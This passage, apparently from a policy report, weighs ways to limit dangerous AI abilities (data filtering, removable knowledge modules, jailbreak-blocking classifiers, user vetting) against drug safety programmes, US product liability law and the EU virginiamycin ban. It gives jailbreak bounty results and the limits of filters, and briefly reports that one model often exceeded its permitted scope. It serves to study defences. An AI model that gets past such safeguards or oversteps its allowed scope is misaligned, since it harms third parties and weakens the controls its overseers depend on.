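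A test on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia compared the method with two filters. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The new method removed more of the model's knowledge of biology than either filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict one. Undoing the removal took as much retraining as it did with the strict filter. Training with the new method needed about 5% or 6% more computing power to reach the same level of general knowledge.

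The method also handles unlabelled documents better than a filter does. Once the reserved parameters have been trained on labelled biology articles, unlabelled biology articles mostly change those same parameters. In an experiment with stories in English and Spanish, the researchers tried to remove Spanish while leaving up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. A filter would have let all of that unlabelled text through. With this method, the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish as it would have from 2% or less of it.

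*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Text on virology, for example, always trains the virology module but only sometimes trains the shared network. After training, the developer can switch any module on or off, so a single training run produces many versions of the model. Training a separate filtered model for each of the five versions compared in the paper would have taken five times as much computation.

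When all the training text was labelled, GRAM removed subjects and kept the rest about as well as filtering did. When only half was labelled, GRAM did better. An ordinary model would need 60% of its normal training to predict text on a removed subject as well as the GRAM model did, and 85% to match the filtered model. Much of that 60% probably reflects a general command of language, which nobody wants to remove.

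Their largest model had 5 billion parameters, and they had not tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They also accept that where a harmful ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method".

Knowledge that a model already has is harder to confine. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge out of a trained model and into removable parts. The training rule from Shilov and colleagues was not enough. After removal, the model still answered 68.4% of the WMDP questions, because the rule does not change what the original parameters have already learned. The paper's fuller method removed more, but it also removed knowledge of adjacent subjects. Suppressing the answers without removing the knowledge behind them left those subjects intact. A method that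 seems to have no side effects may therefore have removed very little.

### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

Methods for removing harmful knowledge work best on rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of the training documents. If a developer removes the few papers that report an obscure laboratory result, the model usually has no other way to learn it and keeps almost all its other abilities.

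Finding a flaw in software, by contrast, requires reading code, following its logic and noticing what the programmer overlooked, and a model learns all of this from ordinary programming text. A filter could remove articles about hacking, but the model would still learn to spot mistakes by training on millions of pages about how to fix them. To remove the skill itself, the developer would have to remove much of what makes the model a good programmer. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* says the company did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to break into software, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy that also made the model better at repairing flaws.

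The good results on cybersecurity do not contradict this. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* used multiple-choice questions, and Roland and colleagues measured how well a model predicted the text of cybersecurity papers. A model could do badly on both tests and still find an error in a program it was given.

Better reasoning might also let a model work out facts that a filter had removed. So far, though, studies by Rathi and Radford and by Roland and colleagues have found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. But the models they tested were far too small to reason like the leading ones, so the question is still open.

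Filtering is also poorly suited to traits. No one knows which documents to remove to make a model warm but never flattering. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made a model easier to push into bad behaviour. They suspect that a model needs some familiarity with a kind of conduct to avoid it, but does not need to know a dangerous fact to refuse to discuss it. Consistent with this, Rathi and Radford found that word-level filtering made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions.

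### Blocking requests and answers

Classifiers leave the model unchanged, so they are the main option for skills that a developer cannot remove, such as the hacking skill in Claude Fable. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described a pair, one for requests and one for answers. The researchers first wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, such as explaining high-school chemistry (permitted) and acquiring restricted chemicals (forbidden). They then used a language model to generate many examples of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. The answer classifier reads each answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

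The team was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which work on most dangerous questions in a field. Someone without expertise would need reliable answers at every stage of making a weapon. If a project had ten stages and an attacker had a 60% chance of a full answer at each, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6% (0.6^10). The stages are unlikely to be independent in practice, but the calculation shows why a safeguard that sometimes fails can still be useful.

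Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a model protected by an early version of its safeguards. About 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total by the company's estimate. None of them got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But with these safeguards, the model would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so it was useless as a product.

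The team then retrained the classifiers with many more examples of harmless content. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the new version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Under the first trial's broader rules, which also covered biological and nuclear weapons, the improved method refused about 1.74%. It wrongly blocked harmless questions more often when they were about chemistry, so it again most affected people working near the forbidden subject.

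A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a system that needs much less compute. They first combined the two classifiers into one that reads each answer together with the request, since an answer can look harmless out of context. This was safer but took more compute. They then added a first check that uses little compute, so that the combined classifier had to read only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. It adds almost no compute because the model has already produced that activity. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

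| System | Computing cost, with the older design at 100 | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check first, then a stronger classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a stronger classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

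The newest design clearly adds less computation than the older one. If the older design added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported, the newest would add less than 1%. It is less certain which of the last three systems is safest, because testers found only two, five and one serious weaknesses in them, respectively, too few to rank them. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak of the third system, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers found no universal jailbreak of the final system in about 1,700 hours.

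A refusal rate of 0.05% means one request in 2,000, which most people would never notice, but the refusals may fall unevenly across users. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) estimates that about 0.85% of requests to a model concern pathogens. If all the refusals fell on those requests, about one in 17 of them would be blocked. The real figure is probably lower, because the classifiers also cover chemical and nuclear weapons. Still, a biologist may be refused much more often than the average user.

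### What the impossibility proofs establish

Classifiers keep improving, but what they can guarantee may be limited. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no efficient prompt filter can reliably distinguish harmful requests from innocent ones.

The main theorem depends on three assumptions. The first, from cryptography, is that some calculations take a long time and have no shortcut. The second is that the filter has no access to the model's internals, although its builders may test the model's answers while training the filter. The third is that the filter has much less computing power than the model. This last assumption is realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive to run, and someone would have to make sure it could be trusted.

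A second theorem concerns filters on answers and holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model, but only where the harm in an answer is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of customer. Instructions for making a known weapon are much easier to recognise. Ball and colleagues also find limits on filters that rewrite requests instead of rejecting them.

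The theorems show that filtering fails for some possible models, but not that it fails for any model now in use. Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a flaw of this kind.

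The proofs also give no failure rate, so a developer cannot use them to estimate how many harmful requests would get through an actual classifier. They do not apply to filters that can read the model's internal activity, such as the probe in Anthropic's newer system, or to knowledge that a model never learned. The results are a good reason to doubt any company that promises perfect filtering. A release decision does not require perfect filtering, though, because a safeguard that stops most misuse may reduce the expected harm enough.

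### Why most flagged requests are harmless

If harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier will flag more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

The classifier catches 99 of the 100 harmful requests, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Fewer than one in 100 of the 10,098 flagged requests is harmful. A company that banned everyone whose request was flagged would ban about 100 innocent users for each guilty one.

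Reducing false positives would raise the share of correct flags far more than catching the last harmful request. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.05% of harmless requests, it would flag about 500 of them along with the 99 harmful ones, so roughly one flag in six would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

A second check can achieve much of this. Suppose a second, equally accurate classifier reviewed the 10,098 flagged requests and made its mistakes independently of the first. It would still flag 98 of the harmful requests but only about 100 of the harmless ones. In practice, two classifiers tend to make some of the same mistakes, which limits the gain. Cunningham and colleagues found that the predictions of their probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, which helps explain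 why combining the probe with a classifier worked well.

### When two people send the same words

All these improvements depend on some difference between harmful and harmless requests, and sometimes there is none. Wybitul gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs to know this, and so might someone who wants to make a virus harder for the body to fight. If both send the same words, even a better classifier or a human expert couldn't tell them apart from the text alone.

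Asking users why they want an answer is not enough, since anyone can claim to work on vaccines. The company needs information that is harder to invent, such as a verified identity, an employer or a safety certificate. It can then isolate a harm by user, giving an answer to one person and withholding it from another. Isolation by content instead sorts requests or knowledge into permitted and forbidden kinds, and treats everyone alike.

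Wybitul proposes using a classifier to recognise when an answer belongs to a sensitive category, then checking whether the user has permission to see it. For moderately sensitive material, an identity check might be enough, at a one-off cost of under $2 per user. For the most sensitive biology, the user might need an official certificate for handling dangerous organisms.

In the example above, suppose that all 10,098 flagged requests had the same wording. Judging by the wording alone, the company could answer all of them or none. Now suppose that it also vetted users, approving 90% of the legitimate ones and 5% of the malicious ones. It could then answer about 9,000 legitimate requests and only about five harmful ones. These approval rates are invented, and more malicious users would pass if they could borrow credentials or already worked at a trusted laboratory.

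Wybitul argues that if companies ask for verification only where they would otherwise refuse to answer, legitimate users lose nothing, because they can still accept the refusal. Requiring verification for questions that a service now answers freely has greater drawbacks. Users would have to link their real names to sensitive questions, which creates a risk of surveillance, and researchers in countries without the right certificates could be shut out. Some harmful projects may also depend entirely on knowledge that ordinary scientists need, so no sensible category of restricted content would cover them.

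Removable knowledge could make such checks more secure. If a service relies on a classifier, unverified users still interact with a model that contains the dangerous knowledge. With a method like GRAM, the company could switch on the virology module only for approved virologists. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive information out of the model and letting only trusted users connect it to a database of that information. This could work because a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it.

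Both arrangements require the developer to host the model. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) tries to extend isolation by user to downloadable models. Everyone receives the same weights, but some abilities work only for people who have a secret key. In the experiments, the locked abilities included a new language and a set of invented facts, and the paper reports that neither leaked into the public version. The developer would still have to trust everyone who held the key, because it could not change the key in copies already downloaded.

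## Thalidomide and isotretinoin in product safety law

Drug regulators have isolated harms by user for decades. Some medicines help one patient and severely harm another through the same molecule, so a manufacturer cannot sell the benefit without the risk. Thalidomide and isotretinoin both cause severe birth defects, but US patients can still get them under strict access rules. A regulator decides whether and how a company may sell such products, and a court may later decide who pays when one injures somebody.

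### Thalidomide's withdrawal and return

The German company Grünenthal launched thalidomide in October 1957 as an over-the-counter sleeping drug. *Unlocking a dark past* (Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape, 2018) recounts that its researchers had been looking for an antibiotic but found that the substance put about 60% of patients to sleep. Pregnant women also took it for morning sickness, although nobody had tested it on them. More than 10,000 children in 46 countries were born with severe deformities, often of the limbs, and the drug left the market in the early 1960s. It had never gone on general sale in the US, where Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the application in 1960 and the agency did not approve it. According to *Thalidomide*, a summary of a later FDA workshop, the episode led to stricter drug approval rules in the US and elsewhere.

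Doctors later found that thalidomide helped people with erythema nodosum leprosum, a serious inflammatory complication of leprosy. The FDA (1998) reported that in controlled trials, skin lesions improved in at least 70% to 80% of patients who took the drug, compared with about 25% of those given a placebo. The agency approved thalidomide for that use alone in July 1998. DePalma (1998), in *FDA Approves the New Thalidomide*, called the accompanying limits on distribution unprecedented. The FDA has since approved the drug for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

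The US manufacturer, Celgene, set up a programme called S.T.E.P.S. to control who prescribed, dispensed and used thalidomide. Zeldis, Williams and colleagues (1999) wrote that the company was monitoring the results and would change the rules if necessary, and suggested the programme as a possible model for other drugs with compelling benefits and profound risks. The molecule was the same one Grünenthal had sold in 1957, but the FDA had made it acceptable by changing who could get it, for what illness and under whose supervision.

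Such controls protect people only where someone enforces them. In Brazil, where leprosy patients also take thalidomide, researchers have reported at least 33 cases of birth defects caused by the drug.

### One target, two effects

The FDA approved thalidomide 12 years before anyone identified the protein behind its effects. *Augmentation of Pectoral Fin Teratogenicity by Thalidomide* recounts that researchers found in 2010 that the drug attaches to cereblon, part of the machinery that cells use to mark proteins for destruction. When thalidomide is attached, cells destroy proteins they would normally keep.

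One of these proteins is SALL4. People born with only one working copy of its gene can have deformities much like those caused by thalidomide. Donovan, An and colleagues (2018), in *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4*, showed that thalidomide and two related drugs, lenalidomide and pomalidomide, make cells destroy SALL4. They also make cells destroy another protein, IKZF1, but its loss does not cause birth defects. Other researchers have proposed that the loss of IKZF1 produces the drugs' useful effect on the immune system.

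If that is right, the benefit and the harm start at the same target but come from the loss of different proteins, IKZF1 for the benefit and SALL4 for the harm. A chemist might one day design a molecule that removes IKZF1 and leaves SALL4 alone, so the harm may be inseparable from the benefit only with today's methods. Lenalidomide and pomalidomide show, however, that altering the molecule is not enough by itself.

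The mechanism also helps explain why early animal tests were misleading. Mice and rats tolerated very high doses of thalidomide. According to *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide*, the drug does not make cells destroy the mouse version of SALL4.

### Step-by-step controls on isotretinoin

Isotretinoin, which the drug company Roche sold as Accutane, treats severe acne. Taken during pregnancy, it can cause miscarriage and serious birth defects. Doctors prescribe it far more widely than thalidomide, often to young women. England and Spain limited prescribing to selected specialists. The US relied on a series of risk programmes, and when one called SMART had limited success, the FDA asked for a stricter one. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* describes the resulting programme, iPLEDGE, which the drug's four manufacturers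 built together and which took effect in 2006.

In its original form, the programme worked as follows:

1. Wholesalers, pharmacies, prescribers and all patients, male and female, registered in a single database.
2. A patient who could become pregnant signed a consent form and had two negative pregnancy tests. She also chose two forms of contraception, to start at least 30 days before treatment, or declared complete abstinence.
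3. The prescriber entered the test results and the contraceptive choices. The patient entered her choices separately, and the two entries had to match.
4. The pharmacy checked the database before dispensing and supplied no more than 30 days' worth of the drug.
5. Each month the patient took another pregnancy test, received more counselling and confirmed her contraception before she could get the next supply. She continued contraception for 30 days after treatment ended.

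The supply limit enforced the monthly checks, because a patient who missed one ran out of the drug. Comparing two people's entries could catch a mistake or a careless answer, but nobody could check whether a patient used the contraception she had named.

### Pregnancies under iPLEDGE

Pregnancies continued, and *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* cites more than 4,600 reported in the US between 2006 and 2017, about 380 a year. The rate peaked at 0.65% in the programme's first year, then settled between 0.3% and 0.5%.

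Published accounts disagree on whether iPLEDGE reduced fetal exposure more than SMART did. The same paper cites evidence of no significant reduction, but *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* reports a significant fall in a study of patients at Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health provider. That study found 29 exposed pregnancies in 9,912 courses of treatment under the two programmes, or about one in every 340 courses. With so few cases, it could not measure a modest improvement precisely.

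The review also describes a study of prescription records from 2004 to 2008, which found that isotretinoin prescriptions fell after iPLEDGE began. Contraceptive use among patients rose slightly at first but showed no lasting change. Part of the programme's effect may therefore have been to discourage people from taking the drug. That would reduce the number of exposed pregnancies without making treatment safer for those who still took it.

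International figures do not show a clear advantage for the strictest system either. Canada's voluntary programme included written consent, two pregnancy tests and two forms of contraception. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* reports 186 to 367 pregnancies among 59,271 Canadian users (3.1 to 6.2 per 1,000), depending on how researchers defined a pregnancy. *Use of isotretinoin among girls and women of childbearing age* gives similar ranges of 3.3 to 6.5 per 1,000 for the US and 3.5 to 6.7 for Germany, but only 0.32 to 0.95 for France.

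The US range covers 1997 to 2017, so it includes years before iPLEDGE. It also relies on reports to the FDA, which probably miss some pregnancies. These figures show that a registry, repeated testing and a limited supply can leave several failures per 1,000 users, even when most users want the controls to work. We cannot tell from them how many pregnancies there would have been without a programme.

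### Weighing a product's risks against its usefulness

State courts, which decide many US product injury claims, often draw on the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Courts can adopt or reject its rules. Section 402A of the second Restatement, published in 1965, made sellers liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to its user, even if they had taken all possible care. Courts can apply this rule fairly easily to a product that left the factory with a part missing, but it is harder to apply when the product is exactly what the manufacturer intended and the alleged defect is in the design itself.

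Many courts answer by weighing the product's risk against its utility. In *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp* (1983), the Supreme Court of New Jersey used seven factors:

- the product's usefulness to its user and the public
- the likelihood and seriousness of injury
- the availability of a safer substitute
- the manufacturer's ability to remove the danger without spoiling the product or making it too expensive
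- the user's ability to avoid the danger by taking care
- the user's likely awareness of the danger
- the manufacturer's ability to spread the cost of injuries through its prices or insurance

Gary O'Brien, aged 23, had dived into an above-ground pool filled to about three and a half feet. His hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom, and he struck his head. An expert for O'Brien testified that wet vinyl was more than twice as slippery as the latex that lines in-ground pools, but knew of no above-ground pool with a different lining. Muskin's expert replied that the slipperiness protected divers by letting their hands glide forward. The trial judge let the jury consider only whether the "DO NOT DIVE" label was adequate. The jury assigned 85% of the fault to O'Brien, which barred him from compensation.

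The Supreme Court of New Jersey upheld an order for a new trial without deciding whether the pool was defective. It held that a jury could find the pool defective if its risks outweighed its utility, even if nobody could make a safer one. It said that a product filling a critical need deserves different treatment from a luxury, and that liability might lead a manufacturer to stop selling a very dangerous product of little use.

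This is the closest product law comes to the argument for refusing general release. A court applying the same factors to a general-purpose model would count its many uses in its favour, while the fourth factor is close to the definition of an inseparable harm. But such a model is a necessity for some people and a luxury for others, and a jury would have to weigh software repair, homework help and companionship together against the one injury in the case. Two juries could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, because one jury's verdict would not bind the next. That was one reason Justice Schreiber, who dissented in part, objected to letting juries make this kind of judgment about a whole type of product.

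New Jersey's legislature later limited the decision by making the lack of a practical and technically feasible alternative design an absolute defence, according to the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions. Toke (1996), in *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs*, counted only three occasions on which US courts had accepted liability for a whole category of product, and legislatures overrode all three.

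### The need for a safer alternative

Under section 2(b) of the third Restatement, published in 1998, a design is defective when a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The injured person has to prove that such an alternative was available, though an expert can describe it without building a prototype. The alternative must also improve safety overall, so a change that protects one group by exposing another to an equal or greater danger does not count.

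Suppose criminals used a general-purpose model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital sued the developer. The hospital might propose the same model with a better classifier as the alternative. Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, one model released with two sets of safeguards, suggest that such an alternative can be practical. The developer could reply that the classifier would block too many legitimate requests or leave other hospitals less able to find flaws in their own software.

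No classifier could have distinguished the criminals from a security engineer if both had sent the same words. The hospital could propose vetting users, but that changes who receives the product, so a court might not treat it as a change in design. Section 2(b) therefore favours the developer most when the harm is hardest to separate. In the argument for refusal, however, inseparability is the main reason for withholding a model.

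The drafters of section 2(b) accepted this consequence. They thought legislatures and specialised agencies were better placed than courts to decide whether a whole category of product should be on sale. James Henderson, one of the two academics responsible for drafting the Restatement, noted in *Restatement Third, Torts* (1997) that courts had refused to call cigarettes and handguns defective when no reasonable alternative was available.

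A comment to section 2(b) allows an exception if a design is "manifestly unreasonable", meaning that it is very dangerous and has little social value. One example is an exploding cigar that injures the victim of a prank. No safer version exists, because a cigar that does not explode is a different product. New Jersey's statute has a similar exception for products that are egregiously unsafe, have little or no usefulness, and either pose a risk that ordinary users cannot be expected to know or threaten serious injury to other people.

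A general-purpose model could meet the condition about other people but would almost certainly fail the one about usefulness. An application that only made fake sexual images of real people would be a much better candidate.

### The special treatment of drugs

William Prosser, who drafted section 402A, added comment k on "unavoidably unsafe" products. Some members of the American Law Institute had wanted to exempt prescription drugs altogether but lost the vote. Prosser's main example was the rabies vaccine of the time, which often had serious side effects but protected people from a disease that was always fatal. Under comment k, such a product is not defective if the manufacturer prepares it properly and gives adequate directions and warnings.

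Some courts read comment k as near-total protection for drug designs, but most applied it case by case. The Nebraska Supreme Court moved from the first approach to the second in *Freeman v. Hoffman-La Roche, Inc.* (2000). Aimee Freeman had taken Accutane, a brand of isotretinoin, for acne and alleged that it caused ulcerative colitis, joint inflammation and eye problems. The court allowed her design claim to proceed, without deciding whether the drug was defective. To use comment k as a defence, the manufacturer would have to show that it had made the drug properly and given adequate warnings, that the benefits justified the risks, and that nobody could have made the drug safer when it was sold.

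That last condition closely fits harms that today's methods cannot isolate. If a court applied it to AI, the defence would weaken as safeguards improved. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra stayed within its permitted scope on tasks where GPT-5.6 Sol often had not. A developer that released a new model with Sol's fault could hardly call the fault unavoidable. But a developer could meet the warning requirement and still leave outsiders exposed, because warning a criminal user does not protect the victim.

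The third Restatement has a separate rule for drugs, section 6(c). A drug's design is defective only if its risks are so great, compared with its benefits, that reasonable and informed health-care providers would not prescribe it to any class of patients. Thalidomide passes this test easily because patients with the leprosy complication have good reason to take it, even though no reasonable doctor would give it to a pregnant woman who could not sleep.

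Henderson and Twerski (2015), in *Drug Design Liability*, explain that the rule is so lenient because doctors know their patients and can usually direct a dangerous drug to the few who need it. Nobody does this for cars, so courts have to judge a car by its effects on all its drivers together. In an earlier essay, *Drug Designs Are Different* (2001), Henderson and Twerski wrote that section 2(b) can sacrifice a minority who benefit from a design to protect the majority, which section 6(c) never does.

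Whether a drug does more good than harm can depend on how well doctors choose who gets it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drug would bring 100 units of benefit to each of 1,000 patients but do 20 units of harm to each of 9,000 others. If everyone took it, it would produce 100,000 units of benefit and 180,000 of harm, a net loss of 80,000. If doctors kept it from 90% of the people it would hurt, the harm would fall to 18,000, leaving a net gain of 82,000. Keeping it from about 45% of them would be enough for the benefit to exceed the harm.

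The Nebraska court rejected section 6(c) because the rule would make recovery "nearly impossible". It discussed the criticism that the rule protects a cosmetic drug as much as a treatment for a deadly disease, provided each suits some class of patients. Doctors also make mistakes, and Henderson and Twerski cite a study that found that drug labels list an average of 70 side effects, far more than a busy prescriber can easily compare across several drugs.

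### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Read literally, section 6(c) would protect almost any general-purpose model, since an informed adviser could recommend it to somebody. But the rule is very lenient because prescribers decide which patients receive a drug, and most people who use a publicly released model never meet an expert who knows their circumstances.

Vetted access, such as Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos to selected partners, comes closer to prescribing. But a developer that vets its own users may profit from every customer it admits, whereas a doctor does not work for the drug's manufacturer. A doctor also sees the patient again, and iPLEDGE required a new check every month, while an identity check at sign-up does little to predict what the user will do later.

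A general-purpose model also has no single indication (the condition a drug treats), so no trial could establish its overall benefit the way the placebo comparison did for thalidomide. Doctors can prescribe an approved drug for other illnesses, but they still prescribe it to a particular patient for a particular complaint.

Both drugs can injure someone other than the person who takes them, so harm to third parties is not unique to AI. But a test can reveal the danger in advance, and the patient usually has strong reasons to prevent it. When someone uses a model to hack a computer, the computer's owner has no connection with the user, and the user wants the attack to succeed. If a registry still has three to five failures per 1,000 users when patients mostly cooperate, a developer should not assume that a similar system would do better against people trying to deceive it. A single failure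 to stop misuse of a model could also harm thousands of people, whereas a failure under iPLEDGE affects one pregnancy.

The two Restatements differ in how they treat people harmed by a product they did not use or consume. *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter from the legal education group CALI, reproduces both. Section 402A of the second Restatement of Torts refers to harm to "the ultimate user or consumer", while section 1 of the third Restatement covers harm to persons generally.

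The comparison with these drugs works better when the danger depends on who receives an answer, as with advice on fasting. A service that knew enough about its users could do some of the screening a doctor does. In cases over harm to vulnerable users, US courts have begun to consider whether chatbots count as products.

### The EU's new liability rules for software

The EU has settled that question in its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, as the legal blog Inside Privacy explains, and the harm can include psychological injury. The injured person still has to show a defect, which the directive defines mainly by the safety that people are entitled to expect. They don't have to propose an alternative design, though an available one could still affect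 what people may reasonably expect.

Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect, or a causal link between the defect and the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These presumptions could matter a great deal for general-purpose models, because even developers cannot fully explain how their models produce an answer.

The directive allows a "development risk" defence when scientific knowledge at the time of release could not have revealed the defect. Comment k, by contrast, can protect a manufacturer that knows about a danger but cannot remove it. A developer that described a risk in its system card would find it hard to argue later that nobody could have discovered it.

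The rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the EU has corrected it. Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many were behind schedule when Reed Smith reviewed their progress in about August 2026. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along, and seven had taken only initial steps. Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain.

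The national laws will also differ. Finland plans to exclude the development risk defence, while Germany will keep it for most products. Finnish and Swedish proposals would make it easier for an injured person to benefit from the presumptions, although Reed Smith doubts that the directive clearly permits this. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a company and must rely on existing national law.

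## The EU's virginiamycin ban and the precautionary principle

A developer usually has to decide whether to release a new model before any harm has occurred. In 1998 the EU faced a similar decision about virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers mixed into feed to make animals grow faster. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply, so the same use that helped the animals grow could also breed bacteria that resist human medicines. The EU banned the additive although nobody had proved that this resistance was reaching people. Its manufacturer, Pfizer, sued and lost. The judgment in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) sets out when EU authorities may act on a risk that science has not confirmed.

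### Why the EU acted without proof

Virginiamycin belongs to a family of antibiotics called streptogramins. European doctors rarely used streptogramins in 1998, but hospitals might soon have needed them as a last resort against enterococci, gut bacteria that can cause serious infections. Some enterococci were becoming resistant to vancomycin, another important antibiotic.

Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed in January 1998. The Danish authorities relied mainly on a report from their veterinary laboratory, which warned that resistance could pass from animals to people (Segnana, 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*). The laboratory accepted that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins. The European Commission then consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition. The committee found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, but said that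 nobody could fully assess the risk without figures on how much resistance passes from livestock to people.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2821/98* (1998) lists the evidence that persuaded ministers to go further than the committee. Researchers had found virginiamycin-resistant enterococci in 22% of food from pigs and 54% of food from poultry. The resistant bacteria from these animals were also resistant to the related human medicines. In one case, a Dutch farmer and his poultry carried strains with the same genetic fingerprint. After the committee gave its opinion, Denmark submitted an experiment in which a resistance gene passed between bacteria in the guts of live rats, but the committee replied that the experiment added nothing new.

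National governments disagreed too. According to Hansard (1998), the British Parliament's official record, the proposed ban failed to win the required majority in a committee of their representatives on 2 December, so it went to ministers. They adopted it on 17 December. The regulation withdrew permission to use virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed. According to Farmers Weekly's *Antibiotic growth promoters set to be banned*, the four made up about 80% of the antibiotics in EU pig and poultry feed. The article also quoted an industry representative who thought the plan premature.

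The ban left four other growth promoters on the market, mainly because they were not closely related to human medicines and did not seem to cause resistance to them. Vets could still prescribe one of the banned additives, tylosin, to treat sick animals. The ministers described the ban as an interim measure and told the Commission to re-examine it by the end of 2000.

### What the court required

Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to suspend the ban until it had decided the case. The court's president refused. As the Court of First Instance's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999) put it, economic interests could not outweigh the need to protect public health. Pfizer then argued that the EU institutions had pursued an unrealistic goal of zero risk and had acted for political reasons. The court dismissed the case in September 2002. Times Higher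 Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002) reproduces the court's own summary, which contains four main rules:

- An authority may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, or on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified".
- It does not need full proof, and it does not have to wait until the harm appears.
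- It must first obtain a scientific risk assessment, as thorough as the urgency of the matter allows.
- It may not demand zero risk. It has to decide what level of risk is unacceptable and then choose a measure to match.

The fourth rule protects manufacturers. Nobody can prove that an additive will never contribute to resistance, so if authorities could demand such proof, they could ban any additive.

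The court also held that scientific experts should estimate how likely and how serious a harm is, and that a politically accountable body should decide whether society should accept it. Segnana quotes the judgment's reason: "Scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority." Politicians may therefore depart from their advisers' conclusions, but they have to explain why, with reasoning of at least the same scientific standard as the advice. The Council had drawn much of its evidence from the committee's opinion but weighed it differently.

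The court also rejected Pfizer's factual arguments. Pfizer said Danish doctors were treating these infections successfully. The court replied that the Council had to consider the whole EU, and that resistance was "a virtually irreversible phenomenon". Pfizer also said new antibiotics could replace streptogramins and the resistant bacteria infected only people with weak immune systems. The court thought it reasonable to preserve as many treatments as possible, and to protect those patients in particular.

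The court applied these rules leniently. It looked only for obvious errors and abuses of power, and did not decide which scientists were right. It found that the committee's brief dismissal of the rat experiment did not count as a scientific opinion, but excused the Council for acting without one because the Council already knew enough. In a parallel case over bacitracin zinc, the committee had given no opinion on the product. The court still upheld the ban, since the institutions had evidence about similar antibiotics and could exclude every "dual-use" antibiotic, meaning one used in both animal feed and human medicine.

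### What happened after the ban

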